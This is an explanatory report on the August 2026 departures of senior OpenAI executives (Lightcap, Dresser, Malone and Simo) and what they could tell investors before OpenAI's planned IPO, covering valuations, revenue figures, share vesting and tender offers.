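# OpenAI's August 2026 executive departures and investor confidence before its IPO

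## The departures and OpenAI's plans to go public

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, was preparing an initial public offering (IPO) in the summer of 2026. In an IPO, a company first sells shares to the general public and lists them on an exchange. Over two weeks that August, news came out that three senior people had left or were about to: Brad Lightcap, who had been chief operating officer until April; Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer; and Chris Malone, the head of data centers. Fidji Simo, who ranked second to chief executive Sam Altman, had given up her full-time post in July because of illness, and most commentary counts her exit with the other three.

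### The March funding round and the June submission

OpenAI closed its largest funding round on March 31. Investors committed $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, according to OpenAI (2026). A post-money valuation is the value that investors put on a private company, including the money raised in the round. The pre-money valuation excludes that money, and here it comes to about $730 billion. Whether the March investors have gained depends on how a later round's pre-money valuation compares with $852 billion, since that round's post-money valuation also includes the new cash it raises.

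Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into the $122 billion round, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to put in $30 billion each. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's money, more than a quarter of the round, depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. OpenAI also raised over $3 billion from individuals through banks, so some private savers had a stake in the company well before any listing.

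In the same announcement, OpenAI said its revenue was $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualized. Annualized revenue, which many reports call a "run rate", scales a recent short period up to a full year. It is therefore not what the company took in over the past twelve months, and a single strong month can change it considerably.

Before an IPO, a US company files a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. It contains a prospectus setting out the company's accounts and the risks for investors. A company may first submit a draft confidentially, so that the SEC can review it before it becomes public. OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had done this, in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). It said that it had not decided when to go public and that "it may be a while", because some of the things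 it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company. Submitting early gave it the option of going public sooner.

Two rivals had taken the same step. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) lists SpaceX, which was preparing an IPO at a valuation of about $1.8 trillion, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion.

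### A 2026 listing was in doubt before August

On the day of the notice, InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don't expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) warned readers not to expect a quick listing. Within three weeks, on June 26, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was weighing a listing as late as 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, repeated that story and cited reports that Altman had rejected an earlier debut at a lower price and was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. CNBC found that the company had set no date and held no pre-IPO meetings with investors. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell as much as 13% on the news. Investors were therefore already reacting to a delay about six weeks before the first August departure.

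Chief financial officer Sarah Friar gave the clearest indication of timing on August 19, when she told staff at an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027" and could list in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect". CNBC reported the remarks from unnamed sources, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Friar also said that annualized revenue had risen 35% so far that quarter, and annualized revenue from business customers 50%. She called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise" and said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility on timing, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*. That seems true of most of the money, but less clearly of Amazon's $35 billion, which a late listing could delay unless OpenAI first reaches the milestone that would also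 release it.

OpenAI's lean towards waiting was public in June, and the reports attributed it to price, so the 2027 date should not be read as a consequence of the August departures. OpenAI's leadership had begun to change in April, when Simo went on leave and Lightcap changed jobs, and outsiders cannot rule out that this also affected the timetable. But Friar spoke after two of the three August exits had become public, and she gave staff a firmer commitment than the "it may be a while" of June.

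Other financial news that month could also have unsettled investors. Dina reports that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, and that Anthropic moved from a loss to a small operating profit while OpenAI's losses widened sharply. It is therefore hard to say how much of any investor unease about OpenAI in late August was due to the departures.

### Fidji Simo steps down in July

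Simo was CEO of AGI deployment, a job that covered OpenAI's products and business and had until recently been called CEO of applications. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or surpass people at most tasks.) On July 9 she announced that she would step down and become a part-time adviser. By her account, quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026), she had gone on leave three months earlier after a severe worsening of a chronic illness she had lived with for seven years, and recovery was going to take much longer than she had expected. She had written publicly about her diagnosis the year before, so there is little reason to look for another explanation.

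Bloomberg, citing an internal memo, reported that OpenAI would split her duties among Friar, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and Greg Brockman, the company's co-founder and president. Reuters could not verify this at the time. Forlini (2026) later confirmed in *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?* that Brockman had taken over the revenue organization, the change most relevant to August.

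Fidji Simo stepped back because of illness, so her decision is not evidence of what she thinks of OpenAI's prospects. OpenAI still loses her work, and Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI*, called this "a huge loss" ahead of the IPO.

### Brad Lightcap, August 11

Lightcap joined OpenAI in 2018, when it was a small research lab, and served as chief financial officer until 2022 and then as chief operating officer until April 2026. By his own account, he set up its first finance, legal, human resources and sales teams, among others. On August 11 he announced that he was leaving to "start something new". He described the venture only as "a few important new things the world will need to get right", said he believed in OpenAI "more than ever", and planned to stay a few more weeks (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*).

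Some coverage, including The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*, gives Brad Lightcap's title at departure as chief operating officer. He had left that job four months earlier, in April, when OpenAI moved him to special projects, where he worked on complex deals and other strategic matters and still reported to Altman. By the time he left the company, his duties had shifted away from running large teams, and OpenAI did not expect his exit to affect operations much, according to a Reuters report relayed in Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap*. That is OpenAI's own assessment, and the company had good reason to sound calm. The dates support it, however, because any harm from losing him as operating chief would have begun in April, when the change drew far less attention.

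Dresser took over most of his operating work. OpenAI had asked her that spring to fill in for both him and Simo, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*.

### Denise Dresser, August 13

Before joining OpenAI, Dresser was chief executive of Slack, the workplace messaging company owned by Salesforce. OpenAI announced her appointment on December 9, 2025, and the Associated Press's *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI’s first revenue chief* (2025) presented the post as new. Her departure became public on August 13, just over eight months later. She had been running a commercial organization of about 1,200 people.

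Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that she had made "the difficult decision" to leave "to pursue other opportunities". OpenAI (2026) announced her departure with the same explanation and added that she would stay for a transition period. However, Garfinkle (2026) writes in *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission* that anonymous sources of her Fortune colleague Emily Forlini suggest OpenAI decided to let Dresser go. Dresser did not respond to Forlini's requests for comment.

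The circumstances fit the second account somewhat better, though they do not settle it. OpenAI named a successor in the same announcement, so it had been recruiting while Dresser was still in the job. Brockman, who had taken over her organization only in early July, decided to hire him. Which account is true matters a great deal to investors. If Dresser chose to leave, a well-informed insider gave up a senior job shortly before a very large IPO. If OpenAI pushed her out, the exit reflects management's opinion of her, and investors can infer little from it about her opinion of the company.

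Her replacement is Dali Rajic, previously president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity firm that Google bought in 2026 for $32 billion. He had led sales at Zscaler, another security company, and at AppDynamics, a software firm where he helped pitch investors on an IPO in 2017. Cisco bought AppDynamics the day before it planned to go public. Rajic started at OpenAI in the week of August 24, which left time for a handover from Dresser.

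OpenAI's annualized revenue from business customers rose 32% in July alone, Axios reports. That growth is compatible with OpenAI wanting a different sort of sales chief for its next stage, which is roughly how the company described the change. It fits less well with the idea that Dresser left because of poor results, although one month's revenue is weak evidence either way and doesn't measure losses.

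### Chris Malone, August 24

Malone had the least senior title of the three, but his work perhaps involved the largest sums. As head of data centers, he worked on Stargate, a program in which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to invest up to $500 billion in US computing infrastructure. *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026. In August, the company reached an agreement for about 8 gigawatts of capacity in southern Ohio.

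The Wall Street Journal broke the news of his exit on Monday, August 24, and OpenAI confirmed it to Bloomberg the same day. He had left the week before, according to *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures* (Hess, 2026). Friar addressed staff that same week.

Most accounts say Malone served for 17 months, while Outlook Business gives one and a half years. Outlook Business dates his start to March 2025. IT之家 checked his LinkedIn profile for its Chinese news report *在职约17个月* (2026) and found the same month. March 2025 to August 2026 is about 17 months, so the longer figure is rounded.

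Neither Malone nor OpenAI gave a reason for his leaving. The company said only that it had "recently reorganized" its infrastructure group and had a strong data center team with clear leadership. Some weeks before he left, Malone stopped reporting to Brockman and began reporting to Sachin Katti, a vice president who had taken over the group. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* names the people who now do parts of his old job. Uday Ruddarraju leads the data center team, Brent Mayo runs building and delivery, and Spas Lazarov heads data center engineering. OpenAI also appointed a chief technology officer for computing capacity but did not name the person.

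OpenAI was also reviving plans to lease entire facilities financed and built by others, and it had put people other than Malone in charge of that effort. Losing a direct line to the president and seeing colleagues take on the newer work are ordinary reasons for an executive to leave, but nobody involved has confirmed that they were Malone's reasons.

### The question for an investor

A departure can matter to investors because the company loses the person's work, or because the person may know something that outsiders do not. OpenAI had cover in place for each of the four executives, but much of the work moved towards Brockman, making the company more dependent on him despite any gain in focus. He took over the revenue organization in July and picked its new chief in August, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* describes him as getting more involved at every level of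 the company.

The second count is harder, and opinion split on it. One commentator saw a "huge red flag", while Brockman saw nothing unusual. The most useful document for judging between them, the draft S-1, was still confidential in August. Outsiders had only a handful of farewell messages, some claims from anonymous sources and the dates of the departures. Given only that evidence, should an investor have thought OpenAI worth less at the end of August than at the start, and if so, by how much?

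## What commentators, backers and OpenAI said

### The "huge red flag"

The most repeated comment in August came from Kevin McCormick, the founder of an AI startup called SignAudit.AI. Channel Insider's *Pre-IPO Pressure Mounts as OpenAI Sees Second Senior Exit in Single Week* (2026) reports that he wrote on X that "the executives leaving OpenAI ahead of their IPO is a huge red flag". He pointed to the pay that executives give up by leaving before a listing. *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟”* (乐天, 2026), a column on a Chinese news site, gives a longer version of his remarks. McCormick said that Dresser had probably walked away from a generous package, which was bad news for OpenAI if the departing executives were not getting as much or more from their next employers.

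McCormick had no obvious way to check that condition. Dresser had not said publicly where she was going, and Lightcap was starting his own venture. Neither outlet describes McCormick as an OpenAI investor or former employee, and his argument required only public facts. He had no evident financial interest in the matter, though being quoted brings a founder attention. He raised a fair question about pay, but he was no better placed to answer it than anyone else following the news.

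McCormick's point appeared in the Chinese column on August 15, nine days before the exit of Malone, the data center chief, became public. He was therefore not reacting to that exit, although later stories presented the two together.

After CNBC quoted McCormick, a founder, other outlets soon attributed his view to unnamed groups. On August 17, TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the exits were "worrying investors". It added that "some industry observers" saw an important warning sign, especially as Dresser might have forfeited substantial pay. McCormick had made the same argument, but the article did not name him. About a week later, Outlook Business wrote that "some investors" had raised concerns about the pace of departures, without naming any.

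Some investors were probably worried. According to 乐天, they were already troubled by competition from Google and Anthropic, cheap "open-weight" models that anyone can download, and the volatility of SpaceX's shares in their first two months of trading. But a post by someone not known to have invested is poor evidence of what investors thought about the departures.

### Backers and a securities lawyer

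The little testimony available from investors is calmer. 乐天 relays an unnamed investor's account that OpenAI's backers had not expected Dresser's exit but saw such turmoil as part of the company's fast pace. Backers of a private company usually see more of its accounts than the public does, and OpenAI's leaders briefed investors on August 14, the day after the announcement. But the backers also had a reason to sound calm, since alarm could lower the value of their shares. Their surprise is more informative than their calm, because they gained nothing by admitting it. It suggests that OpenAI had not prepared many of its shareholders for a change of revenue chief.

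At least one investor, Josh Kushner, may have known beforehand that Dresser was leaving. He introduced her replacement, Rajic, to OpenAI, according to a CNBC report cited by Fortune (2026), though that doesn't prove he knew about her departure.

Ross Carmel, a securities lawyer, told The Verge that executives often leave before a listing, but that it is unusual for so many to go in so short a time. Hayden Field, who covers AI for the outlet, said in The Verge's podcast *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* that her sources held similar views. She called it normal for a company to cut senior salaries before an IPO, because that makes its accounts look leaner. But the timing stood out to her sources, since executives know that a cluster of exits looks bad for the company.

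Carmel could compare OpenAI with other listings, which McCormick and the backers did not try to do. But as a lawyer, he has no special knowledge of why any of the four left. Counting departures at similar companies would test his point better than relying on one lawyer's experience.

Channel Insider, a trade publication for firms that resell and manage technology, was more concerned about customers. Frequent changes at the top can leave a business customer unsure about its account, future support and the product's direction. Dresser stayed on for a time partly to look after those relationships. But Dujmovic writes in *OpenAI’s Revolving Door Leadership Leaves Big Questions Ahead of Its IPO* that Kaylin Voss, the vice president of sales for the Americas, resigned shortly after Dresser's exit, having been at OpenAI for only about five months. Her departure meant that large American customers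 saw two levels of sales leadership change in quick succession.

Dujmovic, who writes for the investment publisher Weiss Ratings, thinks replacing one executive can be healthy. He considers it riskier to rebuild several layers of the sales organization while preparing an IPO, because OpenAI needs its sales staff to turn good models into contracts, renewals and reliable forecasts. He does not count the departures of Simo and Kate Rouch, the marketing chief, against the company, because both left for health reasons.

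As an illustration, Dujmovic also calculates that if investors took 10% off the $852 billion valuation because of doubts about governance and execution, OpenAI would be worth about $85 billion less. He says this is not an estimate of fair value, and he gives no reason for choosing 10% over 2% or 20%. His article for Weiss Ratings ends with an invitation to an investment event, where a colleague who picks startups for their leadership teams was to present a deal. Weiss therefore also had a commercial interest in readers believing that leadership decides everything, but Dujmovic's point about customers holds up regardless.

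### The case for a deliberate change

By another account, OpenAI wanted much of this change. One unnamed source told Axios that the departures were a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Another described Brockman as "a founder in founder mode", Silicon Valley's phrase for a founder who runs the company hands-on, and said he was meeting more customers and teams than ever. Axios concluded that strategy explained these exits better than industry-wide competition for AI talent did.

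Axios does not identify either source or say who at OpenAI held the harsh view of the people who had left. Anyone on Brockman's side had a reason to hold it, because it presents the departures as an improvement rather than a loss. It can't be right about everyone, since Simo was ill and Lightcap had stopped running large teams in April. It fits Dresser better, and there were faint hints of it at the time. Field reports that Altman exchanged friendly posts with Lightcap on X, while TechCentral.ie found that he had not publicly said goodbye to Dresser.

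Much stronger evidence came in November, when The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported that Brockman had called Dresser in August and told her that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. Together with the anonymous claims Fortune had already published, this makes it likely that OpenAI pushed her out, though she called leaving her own "difficult decision".

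If so, McCormick's argument loses its best example, because Dresser did not choose to give up her pay. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known this with any confidence in August, so an investor who assumed the worst about Dresser's motives made an understandable mistake.

When OpenAI announced Rajic's appointment, it also announced a partnership with Chad Peets and RPT Partners, which recruits sales leaders, to help build its sales and marketing team. The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* infers that OpenAI was rebuilding the whole operation. This makes the change look more planned, but it also makes Channel Insider's worry more serious, because a full rebuild could affect many more of the people customers deal with.

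Michael Parekh (2026) extends the argument to the whole company in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI industry. He sees "a deliberate re-planting of responsibilities and assignments" that turns a research lab with celebrity executives into "an operating company with one operator". He argues that having fewer layers of management speeds up decisions and that OpenAI saves some large salaries before its listing. Like Carmel, though, he finds it unusual for so many executives to leave so close together. Parekh relies largely on published reporting, including an article in The Verge, and cites no inside knowledge, so his piece offers an interpretation of the pattern rather than further evidence for it.

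Parekh's argument also has a gap, because a deliberate change can still be a mistake. Whether this one works depends on Greg Brockman. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on apps and its service for developers, told TechCrunch that he likes to say everyone ultimately reports to Greg. *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, includes that remark but also cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. According to the book, Brockman made undeniable contributions to projects such as GPT-4 but also fed the internal rivalry that preceded Altman's brief removal in 2023. Parekh's view is therefore more likely to appeal to investors who trust Brockman to run a large organization than to those who believe Hao's account.

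### Greg Brockman's reply

In a CNBC interview on Monday, August 17, Brockman said the exits were not "actually that atypical", Outlook Business reports. He said OpenAI differed from other organizations because it was "so much in the spotlight" that "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". According to The Verge, he also called OpenAI "a very resilient organization" that had had different sets of leaders in different eras. "I'm constant, Sam is a constant," he said, adding that the company was stronger because of "that resilience and diversity".

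Brockman spoke a week before Malone's exit became public, although some coverage presents his answer as a reply about Malone. He may have known Malone was leaving, because Malone left during that same week and had until recently reported to him, but his public answer covered only Simo, Lightcap and Dresser.

Brockman knew more than anyone else quoted in August. He ran the revenue organization, had chosen Rajic and, if The Information is right, had told Dresser himself that she was out. He also had the strongest reason to reassure people, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and Simo's and Dresser's exits had both added to his authority. Securities law limits what a company may say publicly before an IPO, which gave him another reason to speak in generalities. Field thought he gave his answer mostly because he had to, but she agreed that he and Altman were the two people whose departure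 would matter most.

An OpenAI spokesperson made the same argument to Fortune, acknowledging that the company had many leadership changes and comparing them with those at other fast-growing companies. OpenAI declined to comment when TechCrunch asked about the wider changes, according to Сизов.

Brockman's claim that the exits were typical can be checked against how often senior people leave comparable companies. He named no such companies, so the answer could depend on which ones are chosen. OpenAI was both a very fast-growing startup and a large company about to list, and the first group probably loses more executives than the second.

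His point about attention is also testable in principle, by counting news stories. It is plausible, and Dujmovic grants it, but it is a weak defense. Press attention explains why so many people heard about Dresser's exit, but not why OpenAI changed its revenue chief after eight months. Shareholders in a much less famous company would want to know that too.

The claim about constancy is accurate, with some exceptions. Brockman and Altman had both been at OpenAI since its early days and were still there in August 2026. But the board removed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within about a week, and Brockman resigned in protest before also returning. Brockman had given up most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive, and he took a short leave in 2024. Investors could rely on both men having been at OpenAI for most of its history, but that does not mean Brockman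 had long experience of running its daily business.

No one can test whether turnover has made OpenAI stronger, because there is no version of the company that kept its earlier leaders to compare it with. The closest thing to evidence suggests turnover has weakened the company, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which had overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue by that summer.

### What the July growth figures measure

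In the same interview, Brockman confirmed July growth figures of 20% and, for business customers, 32%. He and Friar had given investors these figures the previous Friday, according to 杨's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI高管接连离职引担忧，总裁“灭火”：其实很正常，只是我们太受关注*.

Reports disagree about what the 20% refers to. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), citing a presentation seen by CNBC, reports it as the growth of the consumer business, while most others report it as the growth of the whole company's annualized revenue. Friar also used it to mean company-wide growth at a Goldman Sachs conference in September, according to 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, and her version is more reliable. Total annualized revenue therefore rose 20% from June to July, and the part from businesses rose 32%.

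The distinction changes how healthy the ChatGPT subscription business looks. If consumers and businesses each brought in half of OpenAI's revenue in June, consumer revenue grew about 8% in July on Friar's definition. On the other reading, it grew 20% and the company's total revenue grew 26%. The even split is roughly right, because Friar told investors in August that businesses now provided most of the revenue, up from about 40% at the start of the year. She had earlier expected the two shares to be equal only at the end of 2026.

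Percentage growth for a single month is also a poor guide to the sums involved. By the second half of August, annualized revenue had passed $40 billion after rising 35% since the end of June. Working backwards gives about $30 billion for June and $36 billion for July. These estimates fit another remark by Friar, who told staff in late July that the month had added more annualized revenue than the whole second quarter. 赵's *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度* reports that OpenAI had put the figure at $25 billion in April. The second quarter therefore added roughly $5 billion and July roughly $6 billion. 赵 used Friar's remark to estimate nearly $60 billion for the end of July, which the August figures rule out.

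Friar and Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, credited the growth to new products: the GPT-5.6 models, an agent for businesses called ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. If they were right, July's growth is weak evidence of how well Dresser ran sales and of what OpenAI would lose without her. July also ended before Lightcap and Dresser announced they were leaving, so Brockman's figures could show that the business was growing when they left, but not that it could manage without them.

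The July figures also did not include OpenAI's poor second quarter. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) reported those results a day after the interview. An investor who had heard only about July would have thought OpenAI's year was going better than it was.

Revenue after August is a better test of whether the exits damaged sales. Sources familiar with the accounts told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that by September 29 OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion and sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. The revenue figure is nearly twice the estimate for July, which is hard to reconcile with any serious breakdown in the sales organization after Dresser left. Strong demand for new models could still hide a smaller loss, and customers who signed up under Dresser would have kept adding to revenue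 after her departure.

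## What leaving before a listing costs an executive

Strong sales in September suggest that OpenAI could manage without the executives who left, but they do not show whether any of those executives knew something bad about the company. McCormick addresses that question by looking at forfeited pay, arguing roughly that executives know more about their company than outside investors do, and that those who leave before an IPO give up shares that may soon be worth a great deal. People give up that much money only if they expect the shares to lose value or they have a better offer elsewhere. On this argument, an early exit is bad news about the company unless a better offer explains it.

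This makes sense, because a costly act is harder to fake than a friendly message. It cost Lightcap nothing to write that he believed in OpenAI "more than ever", whereas leaving before a listing can cost an executive tens of millions of dollars. Whether anyone who left OpenAI in August gave up that much depends on how its share awards work and why each person left.

### Vesting and lock-ups

An employee's share award vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule. Someone who leaves normally keeps the vested part and loses the rest. At a typical American startup, an award vests over four years with a one-year "cliff," meaning that nothing vests in the first twelve months and then a quarter of the award vests at once. Startups have used the cliff to retain new staff for decades, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025), written for Carta, a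 company that manages share records.

OpenAI made new employees wait the usual twelve months for their first shares until April 2025, when it cut the wait to six months. That December it told staff it was ending the wait altogether, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that Simo told staff the company wanted new employees to take risks without fearing that they would be let go before they had any shares. OpenAI announced Dresser's appointment at about the same time, on December 9, and she may have turned out to be the kind of employee the change protects. But senior executives often negotiate their own terms, and nothing public shows whether the new policy covered her.

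The sums are large even for ordinary staff. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). That is about six times the figure for Google around the time of its IPO, after adjusting for inflation. A chief revenue officer probably received far more, but the average does not show how much more.

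Under ordinary vesting, the date of an IPO does not affect how many shares a departing executive forfeits. Someone who resigns the month before a listing loses slightly more than someone who resigns the month after, but only because less of their award has vested. Some private companies add a second condition, that shares vest only after a listing or a takeover, and an executive who leaves before then can forfeit many more. OpenAI has not said whether its executives' awards carry such a condition.

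An IPO mainly makes it easier for people to sell shares they already own, though they usually have to wait. The banks that run an IPO normally ask insiders to agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling for a period after the listing, often about 180 days. Lock-ups commonly bind former employees who still hold shares as well. An executive who left OpenAI in August with vested shares would therefore probably have remained exposed to the share price for many months. For someone who expects the price to fall, selling shares is a much better way to avoid the loss than resigning.

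### The $7 billion tender offer

OpenAI staff had just had a chance to sell shares through a tender offer, in which a private company lets employees or early holders sell at a set price. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI completed the offer, worth about $7 billion, in August at a valuation of $852 billion. The news was public by August 11, the day Lightcap announced that he was leaving.

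OpenAI had been preparing the sale since it closed its funding round in March, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, so the timing may be less telling than it looks. Former employees could also take part, so Lightcap did not obviously need to stay until the sale was over.

Outside investors, including Thrive Capital and SoftBank, bought the shares in earlier tenders. This time OpenAI bought them itself, at the valuation it had agreed with investors in March, so the price is weak evidence of what an outsider would have paid in August. The sale still let staff turn a lot of stock into cash without an IPO, and it cost OpenAI the equivalent of nearly 6% of the $122 billion round.

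The argument about pay depends partly on who could sell shares. While the 2025 tender was still being negotiated, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI required sellers to have worked at the company for at least two years. Lightcap would have easily met that requirement, but Dresser, who had been there eight months, would not. Reports of the August 2026 sale do not include its eligibility rule. If OpenAI kept the two-year requirement, Dresser could not have sold even her vested shares in that sale.

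People who left OpenAI did not necessarily lose the right to sell their equity later. Fortune (2024) reported that three Anthropic founders who had left OpenAI in 2021 seemingly qualified for OpenAI's 2024 tender offer, although Anthropic would not say whether any of its staff took part. A veteran thinking of resigning in 2026 had some reason to expect similar treatment.

Heavy selling by insiders may be a mild warning about a company, and holding back may be a mild sign of confidence. Fortune (2025) and 金融界 together report that OpenAI allowed sales of more than $10 billion in October 2025 and that staff sold $6.6 billion at a valuation of $500 billion. At Anthropic, employees sold less in early 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had wanted to buy, perhaps because some expected a better price after an IPO.

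But people also sell to pay taxes, buy houses or avoid having all their wealth in one company. *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*, a page on the news summary site Particle.news, reports that more than 600 people sold shares in October 2025 and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. Someone who sells the maximum may still hold far more shares and be optimistic about them. Neither the limit nor the number of sellers is public for August 2026, so we can't tell from the $7 billion whether staff were eager to get out.

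### What Dresser and Lightcap gave up

Coverage of the exits gave no figures for either executive's equity awards. Outsiders did not know how many shares OpenAI had granted them, when the shares vested, whether Lightcap sold any in a tender offer, or whether either received severance. Claims about Dresser's forfeited pay, such as the one in TechCentral.ie, were therefore inferences from her short stay.

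More is known about the holdings of OpenAI's two most important leaders. Brockman had to disclose a stake worth nearly $30 billion when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Fore reported in February that Altman owned no shares. If giving up shares is a sign of doubt, keeping $30 billion of them should be some sign of confidence, though a co-founder has other reasons to stay. Altman's decision to stay isn't evidence of either, since he had no shares to give up.

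Suppose OpenAI granted someone in Dresser's position $80 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years with no cliff. About $1.67 million would vest each month. An executive who left after eight months would keep $13.3 million and forfeit the remaining $66.7 million. Under the old twelve-month cliff, the same person would have forfeited all $80 million. Because OpenAI removed the cliff, executives who leave in their first year forfeit less, which makes their departures somewhat less informative.

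The $66.7 million loss doesn't account for any compensation. A severance deal that let another year of shares vest would reduce the loss by $20 million, to $46.7 million. A new employer might replace the entire amount, as companies often do when they recruit senior people.

A rising share price, however, increases the value of the unvested part. If the $80 million was the award's value in December 2025, when OpenAI's most recent tender had valued the company at $500 billion, the March round's pre-money valuation of about $730 billion implies a share price about 46% higher, ignoring any shares issued in between. The unvested part would then have been worth about $97 million.

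With the same award at its original value, someone who left after 17 months, as Malone did, would keep $28.3 million and lose $51.7 million. Someone who left after four years would lose nothing. Lightcap had been at OpenAI for eight years, so any award on a four-year schedule from his first years there had vested long ago. OpenAI may have given him newer awards that had not vested. Those could have been worth a lot of money, but they were probably a small part of his total because the value of early grants had risen so much.

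McCormick's reasoning is also weak because moderate pessimism about the share price does not explain the exit. If the executive with $66.7 million still to vest and no other offer expects the shares to halve, she can still expect about $33 million for staying the remaining 40 months. On money alone, she should leave only if she expects the shares to become nearly worthless, or if 40 months of her time are worth more to her than the shares she would give up.

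With an offer worth $50 million over the same period, she comes out ahead by leaving if she expects OpenAI's shares to fall by more than a quarter. With an offer of $66.7 million, she can leave without losing money even if she expects the shares to hold their value. An investor who sees the exit but not the offer cannot work out what she thinks of the shares. The more money she seems to have given up, the more likely it is that something other than the expectation of a modest fall in the shares explains her decision.

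### Reasons that have little to do with the share price

The clearest exception is Simo, whose reason for stepping back was illness. Few people can have known more about the business, since two-thirds of OpenAI's organization reported up to her when she worked full-time, according to Hinchliffe (2026) in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*. She may not have forfeited much, because some companies let advisers' awards keep vesting, but OpenAI has not said what it agreed with her.

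The argument fails for a different reason if OpenAI pushed an executive out, as it probably did with Dresser, because she did not choose to give up her shares. A dismissed executive is also in a better position to ask for severance than one who resigned.

As far as outsiders can tell, Lightcap chose to leave, and he did so to start something new. Founders routinely accept a loss of pay to build their own company, and someone with eight years of OpenAI shares can afford it. The tender offers may have made leaving easier. Sherwood News suggested in 2024 that the chance to sell shares at a huge profit was one factor in an earlier wave of resignations by at least nine senior people, because long-serving staff had become rich enough to leave. If so, a sharp rise in a company's value can itself cause departures, and investors would be wrong to treat every exit as a sign of decline.

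A rival's offer would fit McCormick's exemption for people who leave for more money. Meta had offered researchers packages of $100 million or more, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that both Google and Meta had offered researchers large awards that vested quickly, sometimes becoming cash within months. Those offers went to people who build AI models, so they are a poor guide to what a sales or data center executive could get. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that it would be "a major shock" if Lightcap joined a competing lab.

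The exemption is also too broad. An executive who gives up OpenAI shares for Anthropic shares of the same current value has compared the two companies and chosen Anthropic. Investors choosing between the two would want to know that, even though the executive lost no money on the exchange. Leaving for cash from an established company would reveal less, because a cautious person might prefer cash to shares in any startup.

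On the public facts, Malone's exit is the hardest to explain away, and it fits the argument better than Dresser's does. He had been at OpenAI long enough to know its largest spending commitments well, but probably not long enough for most of his award to vest. No report has suggested that OpenAI dismissed him, and the change in his job is only a plausible explanation for his leaving.

All of these executives surely knew more about OpenAI than investors did, but an exit can be informative only if it reflects knowledge the market lacks. Some of OpenAI's difficulties were already public. Calcalist reports that Altman wrote in July that "we did not have our best last 12 months ever" and called this mostly his own fault. An executive who left because of a disappointing year would have been acting on information that was also available to investors.

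### How far the odds should move

Weak evidence can still be useful, and the simple calculation below shows how weak this evidence might be. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for OpenAI. "Hidden trouble" means a serious problem that executives know about and investors do not.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies preparing to list, 200 have hidden trouble. Clusters of senior exits occur at 30% of the troubled companies and 10% of the others, or 60 troubled companies and 80 sound ones. If an investor knows only that a company has had such a cluster, the chance of hidden trouble is 60 out of 140, or 43%. That is more than double the original 20%, but the company is still more likely to be sound.

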